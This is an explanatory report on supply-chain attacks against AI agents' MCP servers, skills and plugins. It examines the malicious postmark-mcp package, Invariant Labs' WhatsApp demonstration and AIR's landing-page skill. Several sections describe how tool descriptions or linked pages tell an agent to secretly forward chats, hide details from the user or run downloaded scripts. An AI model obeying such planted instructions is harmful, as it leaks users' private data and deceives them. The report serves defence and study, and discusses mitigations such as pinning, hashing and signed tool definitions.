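# Supply-chain attacks on the plugins and libraries of AI agents: malicious updates and the lag of security review

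## How AI agents come to depend on other people's code and instructions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, sending email or editing files. The company that makes an agent writes only part of what the agent uses. Outside developers supply many of the functions it calls, and they in turn use libraries written by others. A supply-chain attack exploits this dependence by placing harmful code or instructions in a component that the victim already trusts. The component then reaches the victim through its normal channel, often as a routine update. Developers of ordinary software have faced such attacks for years, but with agents, plain English text can carry an attack as well.

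Agents usually connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. In MCP, a tool is a function the agent can call, and the model receives its name and a plain-language description. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol, running on either the user's machine or the publisher's. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), downloads of the protocol's development kits passed 400 million a month in 2026, a fourfold rise within the year. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure measures activity rather than the number of users.

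### One request, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper types "email this invoice to the client" into a desktop assistant that has an email server attached. When the assistant connected to the server, it asked for a list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the protocol's specification, requires each entry in that list to have a name, a description and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The assistant put this text in the model's context, so a third party's words were there before the bookkeeper typed anything.

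The model now generates a structured call, roughly "use the tool send_email with this recipient, this subject line and this attachment". The application around the model, which the protocol's documents call the host, may show the call to the bookkeeper for approval. It then passes the call to the server, where outside code takes over. The server fills in a message and sends it to an email provider, using an access key that the bookkeeper pasted into the settings. One library formats the message and another opens the web connection, and each has dependencies that the server's author may never have looked at. All this code typically runs in a single process, so any part of it can read both the invoice and the key.

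The server then returns a result, such as "message sent", which the model also reads. Text from the third party therefore enters the context again, in the middle of the task.

In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) emphasise tool descriptions. The model chooses its tools by reading these descriptions, which are free text that the protocol does not validate. The input schema also has explanatory fields that can hold further text. Shen and colleagues argue that anyone who controls any of this text can redirect an agent without changing executable code.

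### Libraries, MCP servers, skills and plugins

A library is code that another program loads. Developers distribute libraries as packages, which are versioned units of software. People install packages by name from a registry, a public catalogue such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Many MCP servers are also packages, so installing one for an agent from npm may also install dozens of libraries that the server depends on.

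| Component | What its author supplies | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Code | Inside the program that loads it | Whatever that program can reach |
| Local MCP server | A program and its tool descriptions | On the user's machine | Whatever the user's account can reach, unless a sandbox confines it |
| Remote MCP server | Tool descriptions and results | On the publisher's machine | What the agent sends, plus any account the user has connected |
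| Skill | Written instructions, often with scripts | In the model's context; scripts run wherever the agent works | Whatever the agent may do |
| Plugin | A bundle of skills, tools and code | Depends on the part | The combined reach of its parts |

A local server has broader permissions than its settings suggest. In the example in the Model Context Protocol project's beginners' guide, the user lists the folders that a file-handling server may open. But the guide warns that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation the user can. The folder list is an argument to the server's own program, which has to enforce it, so a malicious version could ignore it.

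A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows for a given task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a skill loads in stages. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's full instructions. It opens other files only if the instructions refer to them. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and only the output enters the context, so the model acts on the result without having seen the source code.

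The same authors define a gap between what a user approves and what a user grants. The user approves only the abilities that a skill declares in its description and optional fields, after reading at most the instructions as they stood that day. The skill gets access to everything the agent can do, in every later session, because the specification doesn't require the agent's software to hold a skill to its declaration. The approval also applies to the skill's identity rather than its contents, so it carries over if the skill is altered. How much damage this access permits depends on the product. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's programming interface but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which offers isolation as an option.

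A plugin is an installable extension of an agent or code editor. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's installation guide, a plugin can add skills, other agents, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. It can also declare other plugins as dependencies, which Claude Code installs along with it. Once the user enables a plugin, its MCP servers start automatically and their tools appear among the agent's standard ones, according to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, so a person who wanted one command may end up running several programs.

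### How updates arrive

Packages carry version numbers, usually in three parts. By convention, a change from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3 signals a small fix, to 1.5.0 a new feature, and to 2.0.0 a change incompatible with older versions, but nothing enforces this. A developer who depends on a package can request one exact version or a range. In npm, the range `^1.4.2` accepts any version from 1.4.2 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Developers like ranges because fixes, including security fixes, arrive without anyone having to ask for them.

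In a hypothetical example, an email server depends on a library called example-mail. On Monday the newest version, 1.4.2, is harmless. On Tuesday an attacker who has stolen the publisher's credentials releases 1.4.3, which formats mail as before but also copies the user's access keys.

| What the server's project requests | Fresh installation on Monday | Fresh installation on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
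| `^1.4.2` | 1.4.2 | 1.4.3 |
| `1.4.2` | 1.4.2 | 1.4.2 |
| `^1.4.2` with Monday's lock file | 1.4.2 | 1.4.2 |

With the bare range, version 1.4.3 arrives on Tuesday without a decision or a warning, because it satisfies the request and is newer. It is a malicious update, meaning a harmful new version, or harmful new content, that comes through a channel users already trust. Requesting exactly `1.4.2` is a form of pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version or content hash so that it does not update automatically. A lock file pins the whole tree of dependencies. It records the exact version of every package in an installation, normally with a hash of its contents, and later installations use the same versions until someone refreshes the file.

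However, pinning a package does not pin its dependencies. If a user starts the email server at an exact version, npm still chooses its dependencies' versions from the ranges the server's author specified, because the author's lock file is normally not published with the package.

Many agent users never pin a version. The Model Context Protocol guide tells readers to configure Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to launch the file server whenever the application opens, using the command `npx -y` and a package name with no version. The command npx runs a package without a separate installation step. According to npm's documentation, it asks the user before downloading a missing package into a cache folder, and `-y` approves the download in advance. Whether the user gets the newest release at every start depends on the command and the cache. Adding the tag `@latest` makes npx check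 the registry for the current version each time. Without it, npx may reuse an old copy, as one user complained in a bug report about version ranges (jeff-an (2024), in *npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match*). An outdated cached copy annoys most people, but it can also protect them by accident from a malicious release. A new laptop or freshly built container has no cached copy, so npx downloads the current release.

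A plugin's update policy depends on the marketplace, or plugin catalogue, it came from. Claude Code turns automatic updates on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and leaves them off for community and third-party ones. When they are on, the program downloads new versions after a session starts and loads them in the next session. This default relies on trust in the publisher, so a hijacked release from a trusted publisher would spread fastest. According to a reply to a plugin developer in the Cursor editor's forum thread *Plugin Update & Version Management*, plugins from a bare GitHub address do not update the way marketplace plugins do. Skills often come from a git repository too, and unless the installer records a particular commit, the user gets whatever the repository holds at the moment of download.

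The publisher of a remote MCP server can change its code without issuing a release. The publisher edits the program on its own machine, and the next call reaches the new code. The tool descriptions can change too. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and defines a notification for announcing a new list. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, a change by Sørnes and Zubiaga, makes the Zed code editor respond to this notification by reloading the tools automatically, without a restart. Developers want this behaviour because it lets a server gain features while people work. It also allows a tool or skill to behave differently after a user or reviewer has approved it, which security writers often call a "rug pull".

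According to the essay *Why MCP security is different*, the operator of a remote server can switch descriptions at will or on a timer, whereas a local server needs a package update that the user must install, which gives the user a chance to inspect it. This contrast holds for users who update by hand but weakens considerably when a startup command fetches the updates. The essay also acknowledges that few people look at what an update changed.

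### When the supplied code runs

A package can run code during installation, before anyone uses it. It does this through an install script, which the package manager runs automatically and which legitimate packages mostly use to compile parts written in C or C++. For most of npm's history, every package in the dependency tree could run install scripts, including dependencies of dependencies. According to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026), the attacker who compromised axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests, relied on this. The attacker published a clean version of a helper package, waited eighteen hours, published a second version with the payload, and then made the compromised axios release depend on it, so that installing that release also installed a remote-access trojan.

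npm has since changed course. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that the new version would run no install scripts from dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them. Version 12 appeared on 8 July 2026, eighteen months after the rival package manager pnpm had made the same change, by the registry timestamps that Stéphane Robert's blog collected. Socket, a firm that sells protection against malicious packages, claims that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at install time. (A credential stealer is malware that collects passwords, keys and access tokens and sends them to the attacker.) If that is right, the new default closes the most-used door, at least for people who have upgraded. Install scripts were not the only way in, though. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*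 (2026) disclosed that a dependency fetched from a git repository could run code during installation even when the user had switched scripts off.

A less familiar way for a Python package to run code is to place a small configuration file, ending in .pth, among the installed libraries. Python executes certain lines of these files whenever the interpreter starts, so malicious code there runs when any Python program starts in that environment, even one that never uses the package. More commonly, code runs when a program imports the library, or only when someone calls the function that contains it. An MCP server can therefore install and start normally, then run malicious code only when the agent sends it real data, such as an invoice. A scan of the installation would find nothing wrong, and blocking install scripts would not prevent the attack.

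Instructions in a tool's description take effect when the host puts the description in the model's context. Those in a skill's description take effect at startup, even in sessions where nobody uses the skill.

### Who can release a new version

Registries have traditionally used publishing tokens to decide whose uploads to accept. A token is a secret that lets its holder release new versions of a package. Developers store tokens on laptops and in automated build systems, and anyone who copies one can publish as if they were the developer. If an infected package puts a credential stealer on a maintainer's machine, the attacker can use the stolen tokens to infect that maintainer's packages too. Some npm tokens also bypass two-factor login so that unattended builds can publish. Socket reports that npm began to withdraw the most sensitive uses of these tokens along with version 12.

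Trusted publishing replaces the stored secret with a temporary credential. The developer tells the registry in advance which repository and build procedure may release the package. At release time, the build system proves its identity to the registry and receives the credential, which expires shortly afterwards, so there is no long-lived token to steal. In February 2026, GitHub began letting developers configure trusted publishing for many npm packages at once.

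A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a release. It lets a reader compare a package with its stated source repository. A version that an attacker uploaded from a private machine with a stolen token would lack a valid attestation. However, a valid attestation does not show that the code is safe. If an attacker gets a harmful change into the source repository or takes control of the build procedure, the approved system builds and signs the malicious version, and the attestation is accurate. A publisher who turns dishonest can also release malicious code with a valid attestation.

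### Attackers, and the points where someone might look

Li and colleagues' threat model for skills also applies, with little change, to the other components. Their attacker can publish under any identity, alter a component after people have installed it, register package names on public registries and control web addresses from which a component fetches content. The attacker may also take over an honest publisher's account and so gain all its users. The model excludes attackers who can tamper with the language model itself, break cryptography or force anyone to install anything. The attacker aims to run code on the user's machine, read and transmit data, alter the agent's behaviour in later sessions, or steer the agent towards the attacker's ends while the user believes it is doing ordinary work.

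Against this attacker there are five points at which anyone might examine a component.

The first opportunity for review is at publication, when the registry receives a new version and could scan it or hold it back. Agent extensions have moved away from this check. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, had to pass automated and human review before entering the store, and their code ran on the provider's servers. Li and colleagues report that neither MCP nor the major community marketplaces for skills require review. But OpenAI's plugins took programming skill to write, their format could not express longer procedures, and few developers adopted them.

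Listing is a separate decision, because a curated catalogue may only link to a repository whose contents can change the day after the curator reads them.

When a user installs a plugin, Claude Code shows a pane listing the commands, skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add. For local and custom marketplaces, the pane may show only a note that the components will be discovered during installation. Users who want to check the components' code have to read it themselves.

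When an update arrives, someone could compare the new version with the old one. A release delay, a rule that refuses any version younger than a set age, allows time for that comparison. The exposure window is the time between malicious content becoming available to install and the registry removing it. A check that finishes after the window closes does not protect anyone who installed the content during it.

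While a tool is in use, the host can monitor what it does or ask a person to approve each call. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, reports that human approval is the main defence at this stage and often the only one.

Different parties control these points. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) divides an MCP system into six layers (model provider, host, client, server, transport and registry) and assigns each known attack to the layer that could stop it earliest. It also maps existing defences onto these layers and finds that most focus on individual tools, with gaps at the host, the transport and the registry. The map covers published defences, so it may miss what companies do internally. The gaps are consistent with a situation in which each party can reasonably assume that someone else is responsible for checking.

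### What agents change

Much of this dependence carries over from earlier software. Gaire and colleagues point out that npm, PyPI and the browser-extension stores also began as open systems and added signing and publisher checks after they were abused. Ordinary libraries also run millions of times without anybody watching.

A conventional attack needs malicious code, which a scanner can at least search for, but an attack on an agent can be written in plain language. It may be enough for a tool description or skill to contain an instruction to include the contents of a private file in the model's next call. Every program involved then works as designed. Li and colleagues compare this to a similar problem with database queries, which developers solved by sending the command and the user's data through separate channels, so that the database never runs data as a command. A skill's instructions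 and the material it works on both reach the model through one channel, as the same kind of text.

The other difference is who decides on the calls. A programmer who uses a library specifies when to call it and with what data, in code that a colleague can read. An agent chooses the tool during the task, fills in the inputs from whatever data it has, which may be private, and may call the tool dozens of times. The Model Context Protocol specification says only that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, which leaves the decision to each application. The protocol's maintainers (2026) acknowledged that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, and that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes. Servers can label their tools, for instance as read-only, but the maintainers warn that a tool labeled read-only may still delete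 files, and clients must not rely on labels from servers they do not trust.

Even a careful user who reads each prompt sees only the tool's name and the inputs the model proposes to send. The prompt does not show what the server does with those inputs. When postmark-mcp, an email server, began copying its users' messages, the request on the screen could still look ordinary.

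## postmark-mcp: an email tool that began copying its users' messages

Postmark, part of the software company ActiveCampaign, delivers receipts, password resets and other automated email for businesses. In 2025 it released an experimental MCP server that let assistants such as Claude send mail through a customer's Postmark account. Playbooks' directory entry, *Postmark MCP server*, dates the release to 25 May. Postmark's launch post, *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server*, told users to copy the code from GitHub and point their assistant at the local copy. Postmark had not published the server on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was still available there.

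In September another developer copied Postmark's code, published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp, and released a series of versions that worked like the original. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of outgoing emails to an address on a domain that seemed to belong to the developer. Koi, a security firm that sells a gateway for screening such packages, disclosed the case on 25 September and called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

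### What the added line did

The server offered four tools, which sent ordinary emails, sent emails from stored templates, listed the templates, and fetched delivery statistics. In the tool for ordinary emails, the added line put a fixed address in the BCC (blind carbon copy) field of each message before the server passed it to Postmark. Postmark then delivered the email to its intended recipient and sent a copy, with any attachments, to the attacker, whose address the recipient could not see.

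At least one malicious version of the server copied only ordinary emails and not those sent from templates, although Koi wrote that it copied every email. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) printed the full code of version 1.0.18, the last release, and the line that added the hidden copy appears only in the tool for ordinary emails. Password resets, which Koi listed first among the stolen messages, are typically sent from templates. They also usually come from a company's website, which contacts Postmark directly rather than through an agent's MCP server. The line exposed what agents wrote and attached in ordinary outgoing messages, which could include invoices and confidential documents. It did not give access to anyone's inbox, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reported that it gave access to all emails.

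The agent had no way to detect the copying. The email tool accepted a recipient, a subject, a body and a few optional inputs, but no BCC address, so the model produced the same call whether version 1.0.15 or 1.0.18 was running. The server returned a normal confirmation with a message number, the recipient and the subject. A scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious instructions would have found nothing, because the descriptions were harmless. Snyk, which offers such a scanner, acknowledged that the attack used ordinary code and did not manipulate the model.

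The user's approval prompt looked ordinary too. Network monitoring would have helped little, because the user's machine contacted only Postmark, as usual, and Postmark's servers delivered the copy. Snyk advised companies to block the attacker's domain on their networks, but a firewall there would not detect that delivery. PowerDMARC, which sells email-authentication services, points out that the messages also pass authentication checks, because they come from the customer's approved infrastructure. The hidden copies should have left a trace in the customer's email logs, which Snyk and Postmark both told users to check, but few people had a reason to do so before the news broke.

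### Two days of good behaviour

Koi describes postmark-mcp as a tool that developers had recommended to their teams and relied on daily, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The publication dates don't match this account.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Postmark releases the genuine server on GitHub |
| 15 September | The copy appears on npm as version 1.0.0 |
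| 17 September | The developer releases the malicious version 1.0.16, and 1.0.18 by the end of the day |
| 25 September | Koi publishes its report; Snyk finds the package gone from npm |
| 26 September | A public database of malicious packages lists it |

Snyk's timeline gives the dates of the first and last releases, and The Hacker News dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. A scan page from ReversingLabs, another security vendor, supports the first date because it listed version 1.0.9 as fourteen days old on 29 September. Unless the developer skipped numbers, he released ten versions on the first day. The harmless period lasted about two days, so Koi's "months" makes sense only as a general warning.

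Other accounts also describe trust built slowly. Postmark said in its statement that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) uses the case to illustrate an attacker who establishes trust over time. However, the number of versions does not show how long anyone used them.

The developer's motive is unknown, since he answered neither Koi nor the journalists who wrote to him. Koi speculates that he was honest at first and betrayed his users after running into money trouble or receiving an offer. But the malicious release came only two days after the first one, so it seems at least as likely that he planned it from the start.

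### A borrowed name and a genuine account

If the package had almost no history, people who installed it must have trusted something else, probably Postmark's name. The code was Postmark's too, and its author field still named the Postmark employee who wrote the original, so a user who looked him up would have found a real person at the right company. The npm account that published the package belonged to someone else, but it also looked respectable. It held 31 other packages, and Koi found a matching GitHub profile with a real name and ordinary projects.

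Postmark stated that it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package", that it had published no MCP server on npm before the incident, and that its email service remained secure. Even specialists needed time to work out which project was official. In an early copy of its post, Snyk reported that Postmark's genuine GitHub repository had just disappeared and could not say whether the attacker had compromised it. The repository later returned.

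npm does not check that the publisher of a package has any connection with the company in its name. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that publishing takes only an account and one command. Names are a poor guide for MCP servers in particular, because so many developers write connectors to other companies' products. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected npm packages whose names differed only in an affix such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". It found 408 such groups, and in 80.6% of them the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers may be perfectly honest, but a user cannot tell from the name which of them works for the vendor. Slack was in a similar position to Postmark when *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* appeared: it had no official server, and PyPI carried two unofficial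 ones with its name.

Postmark has since published an official npm package under the scope @activecampaign. A scope is a name prefix that only its owner can publish under, so it identifies the publisher, unlike the bare name postmark-mcp.

The attacker owned the publishing account, so he needed no stolen password or token. Attacks like this predate AI agents. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) describes attackers who published a useful package, got a popular project to depend on it, and then released a malicious version. After a run of attacks that September, GitHub announced measures for npm, including two-factor login and trusted publishing, that protect publishers' accounts from outsiders. They do not guard against a malicious publisher, and Semgrep observes that they also do not address people's readiness to install packages from unofficial sources.

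### How many emails?

Koi reported 1,500 downloads "every single week", while The Hacker News gave a total of 1,643. The two figures largely cover the same downloads, because the package was on npm for about ten days and a weekly count taken near the end would include most of the total. The package did not sustain 1,500 downloads a week over a longer period.

From the weekly figure Koi estimated the number of stolen emails. It assumed that 20% of the downloads were in active use, which gives 1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent between 10 and 50 emails a day through the server:

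- 300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day
- 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Only the download count of 1,500 is a measurement, and Koi presents the result as a guess. If 2% of the downloads were in use instead of 20%, the same calculation would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine misstated the first step by starting from 15,000 users, 20% of whom would be 3,000, not the 300 it reported.

The assumption that every active download represents a separate organisation is also weak. One developer can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages too. npm said in an older post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, that several thousand private mirrors copied the registry's contents. If the developer used every version number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, the total averages fewer than 90 downloads per version, and machines may account for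 many of them. Some downloads were also of harmless versions.

Dave Ferguson, a product director at ReversingLabs, suggested that the attack may have been only a test, because the genuine project on GitHub had two stars, which are similar to bookmarks. Stars are a poor measure of interest, and the Playbooks directory shows 15. But neither Koi nor Snyk identified an organisation whose mail had been copied, and the number of stolen messages could be far below Koi's range.

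### Detection and removal

Koi says its automated "risk engine" flagged the package because version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier versions, and its researchers then examined the code. Koi claims the engine caught the change the moment it appeared, but gives no date for the alert. It published its report eight days after the malicious release. The exposure window was therefore seven or eight days, which agrees with the week given in BleepingComputer's report, reposted as Digitpatrox's *Unofficial Postmark MCP npm silently stole users’ emails*. The public record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed early on 26 September. By then the package could no longer be installed from npm, but the record could help people find installed copies.

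Koi and BleepingComputer both say the developer deleted the package himself. Koi had written to him and reported the package to npm, and BleepingComputer reports that the package disappeared the day after its own enquiry. Snyk does not say who removed it.

One of npm's rules casts doubt on part of the usual account. The owner of a package more than 72 hours old can withdraw it only if it has a single owner, no other public package depends on it, and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. ReversingLabs lists one contributor and no dependent packages, so the first two conditions probably held. But with 1,500 downloads in its last week, the package would have failed the third. Either npm's staff removed it, or weekly downloads had dropped below 300 by the time the developer removed it. In the second case, most of the 1,643 downloads came during the burst of releases in the first three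 days, and few people downloaded the malicious version afterwards. This inference from the policy conflicts with BleepingComputer's report, which attributed about 1,500 downloads to the malicious version alone.

Removing the package from npm stopped new downloads but did not affect existing installations. An installed MCP server is a set of local files, which the assistant starts without checking whether the package is still on npm. Someone who had installed version 1.0.16 would keep sending hidden copies of their emails until they uninstalled it or cancelled the Postmark access key it used. Automatic updates could not fix this, because the deletion left no clean newer version to fetch. Koi went too far in calling all 1,500 weekly downloads compromised after assuming that only a fifth of them were in use.

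### What a review could have shown

A company that reviewed version 1.0.15 before letting its staff use it would have found no harmful code, because there was none. Comparing it with Postmark's repository would have made it look even safer, since BleepingComputer described the copy as a perfect replica. Automated scanning would have produced a similar result. ReversingLabs' scan of version 1.0.9 found no tampering, known vulnerabilities or exposed secrets, apart from the malware label that ReversingLabs attached to the whole package after the attack was reported.

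Examining the code of version 1.0.15 could not have revealed the malicious line, because the developer had not yet added it. Checks on the package's origin would have been more useful. The same scan reported that the package was very new, that it declared no source code repository, and that few other public packages included it. The reviewer could also have seen that the publishing account was not Postmark's and that Postmark's instructions mentioned only GitHub. These signs would not have proved bad intent, since many harmless packages share one or two of them, but they gave a careful company enough reason to use Postmark's original.

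Comparing versions would have exposed the attack immediately. Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found that the BCC line was the only notable difference. The line contained a fixed address, on a domain unrelated to Postmark or the user, that the user could neither see nor change. A BCC field is not suspicious in itself, and Postmark's current server offers one as an option, but a person reading the comparison would need no special training to question that address. A conventional malware scanner might well miss it because, as Semgrep points out, the code was not disguised and did not steal passwords or keys.

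Someone had to compare the new version with the previous one before it ran. The developer released the malicious version two days after the package's first version, and after at least fifteen earlier versions in all. A user whose startup command always fetched the latest release received it with no pause for inspection. If a company had approved "postmark-mcp" by name after reading version 1.0.15, that approval would still have been on file while version 1.0.16 copied its mail.

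## Two experiments in which a tool changed after it was approved

The developer of postmark-mcp had to publish version 1.0.16 to start copying mail, so Snyk could compare that release with the earlier one. Other components can become harmful without a new version to inspect. An agent receives a tool's description again each time it connects to the server, and a skill may send the agent to a web page whose owner can edit it at any time.

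Two security firms have demonstrated how a tool can change after it is approved. In April 2025, Invariant Labs built an MCP server that gave a harmless tool description when the user approved it and a different one later. In June 2026, AIR reported on a skill whose files stayed the same while the page they linked to changed. Both firms sell protection against the weakness they demonstrated. Invariant Labs advertised its product in the post describing its experiment, and AIR has raised $50 million for a firewall that evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

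### Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop, connected to two MCP servers. One was an ordinary WhatsApp server that let the agent read and send the user's messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

At the first launch, the fact tool's description was a single accurate line, and a user who read it before approving the server would have had no reason to object. From the second launch, the same program supplied a description that instructed the model to redirect any outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and attach the user's recent chats. The new description gave a technical pretext for this and instructed the model not to tell the user the details.

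One tool's description can affect another tool because the model reads all the descriptions together and follows instructions inside them, as kayssel explains in *MCP Security*. Nothing in the context restricts a description to its own tool, so the attacker's instruction was in the model's context when it prepared a call to the WhatsApp server. The model did not have to call the fact tool, and the attacker did not change the WhatsApp server's code. Invariant Labs adds that sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the attack depended only on the model following instructions.

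The user still had to confirm the message before it went out. The confirmation window showed a phone number where a user might expect a contact's name, and a message that appeared to say only "Hi". The stolen chats came after a long run of spaces, so the user had to scroll sideways to see them, and Cursor often hides the scroll bar. Unlike with postmark-mcp, the user could have found the evidence on the screen, but few people would have known to look for it.

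Invariant Labs says the attack could extract a user's entire chat history "when in context". The agent could pass on only what it had already fetched, because the changed description called for the result of an earlier request to list chats. The post shows that the attack can work but gives no number of trials or success rate. PolicyLayer, which publishes a reference on MCP security and sells controls for agents, classes the case as research and not as an attack on real users.

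Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, and the agent read them when it listed the chats, then leaked the victim's contacts. This attack was harder to achieve because the researchers had to disguise the instructions as part of the surrounding data. They suspected that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description. A defence that prevents descriptions from changing would not block this attack.

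### Whether the client asks again

The protocol's notification of a changed tool list prompts the client to fetch the list again, but the client's developers decide whether to involve the user. Invariant Labs' server did not need the notification, because the description changed between two launches and a client requests the tool list whenever it connects. To notice the change, the client would have had to keep the old list and compare it with the new one. According to Invariant Labs, clients in April 2025 did not tell users when descriptions changed, and only some showed the descriptions at all. The software developer Simon Willison responded that this part of the attack was preventable, and that clients should show users the initial descriptions and alert them to any changes.

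The evidence on whether clients do so in 2026 is indirect. PolicyLayer, in a page citing sources consulted in April 2026, still advised against letting a changed list silently replace the old one and called for explicit re-approval. This advice suggests that the main clients did not already require it. PolicyLayer also noted that many clients shorten long descriptions when displaying them. The change to the Zed editor described earlier reloads tools automatically, although the program could still prompt the user elsewhere. Neither source tested the leading clients, and some may well ask again. Users who have not tested their own client should assume that a description can change without notice.

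### Hashes and signatures for tool definitions

A client can detect changes with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from text. Changing even one character produces a different hash. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its name, description and input schema. It recomputes the hash whenever it loads the tool list. If the two hashes differ, it disables the tool and shows the user the old and new text side by side.

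This would have exposed Invariant Labs' server at its second launch. The user would have seen a one-line description about random facts replaced by long instructions about WhatsApp. Questioning that change takes no more expertise than questioning the hidden address in postmark-mcp. But honest developers also revise descriptions, to correct mistakes or to help models choose the right tool, and every revision would produce another prompt. People who see many harmless prompts tend to stop reading them.

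Whether pinning detects a changed tool depends on what the client hashes. PolicyLayer recommends pinning MCP servers by the hash of their package, so that a changed server needs new approval. That works against a malicious release such as postmark-mcp 1.0.16. It would have missed Invariant Labs' attack, which PolicyLayer discusses in its reference, because the package contained both tool descriptions from the start and its hash never changed.

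Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) in 2025, which adds digital signatures to tool definitions. The provider signs a definition with a secret key, and the client uses the matching public key to verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. Each version is fixed, so a provider who wants to change the wording or widen the permissions has to issue a new version, and the user must approve the tool again.

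In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the attacker was the provider and could have validly signed both descriptions. ETDI protects against this by fixing versions and requiring renewed approval, for which a stored hash would also be enough. The signature helps more against impersonation, since the developer of postmark-mcp could not have signed a definition as Postmark, but only if the client supports signatures and the user expects one from that company. A signed definition also covers only a tool's description, so the code behind it can change freely. In postmark-mcp, the descriptions stayed accurate about everything except the hidden copy.

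### AIR's landing-page skill

AIR published its report, *The Story of Skills*, on 22 June 2026. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) compares the report's account with the traces the experiment left on GitHub. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour. The firm wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which asks users about their brand and then builds a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google.

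The skill's main file, *brand-landingpage*, contains no malicious code. Its instructions are for the agent to consult the documentation for Stitch's software development kit (SDK), the library through which programs use the service, before the interview starts. The agent is also supposed to treat this documentation "as the ground truth", install the SDK if it is missing, and handle the setup without bothering the user with technical details. The two documentation links at the end of the file point to a domain that belonged to AIR and had Stitch in its name.

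Hoppe observes that an honest author would write the same instructions for a new and changing library, and that only the address was wrong. Other instructions in the file even look cautious, such as never displaying the user's access key, and saving finished designs from the SDK's own response instead of making arbitrary web requests. The order of the steps also helped the attack, because the agent consults the documentation to confirm that the SDK is up to date even when the user already has it. A change to the page could therefore reach people who had installed the skill weeks before.

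To get people to trust the skill, AIR then submitted it to a marketplace repository on GitHub with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, according to The Hacker News. The maintainers merged it after a few days. Stars apply to a whole repository, so a skill that nobody had tried now appeared under the star count of the entire collection. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. The file is written for a user who "understands APIs, environment variables, and HTML", but the advertisement targeted people less likely than such a user to question an installation step.

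At first, the links led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. The firm called this harmless. It was harmless compared with what the script could have taken, but the email addresses were personal data from real users.

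Hoppe's claim that users gave permission to run the code when they installed the skill is too strong for agents that ask before they run a command, as Claude Code can. But an earlier approval may already cover the harmful command. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a skill for editing presentations that contained an instruction to upload the finished file to an outsider. Whenever Claude Code asked for permission, the researchers chose the option to allow the action and not ask again. Editing slides normally requires Python commands, so the agent usually had the permission it needed before it reached the upload script, and it ran the script without asking. A user of AIR's skill who had approved an installation command in the same way might also not have been asked again.

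### What the scanners examined

Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe. The Hacker News names Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those built into the skills.sh registry. These scanners examine a skill's files but not the pages it links to. Even a scanner that followed the links would have passed the skill, because the linked page showed Google's own documentation at the time.

Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, an entry in a catalogue that rates skills, supports this result independently of AIR. It shows a pass from Snyk's security scan with no findings, and a quality score of 94%. The automated quality review quotes the phrase about the ground truth as a good reason for leaving technical details out of the file, so the sentence that gave an outside page its authority helped the skill's rating. The review measures how well the instructions are written, not whether they are secure, but its score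 appears next to the security result on the page.

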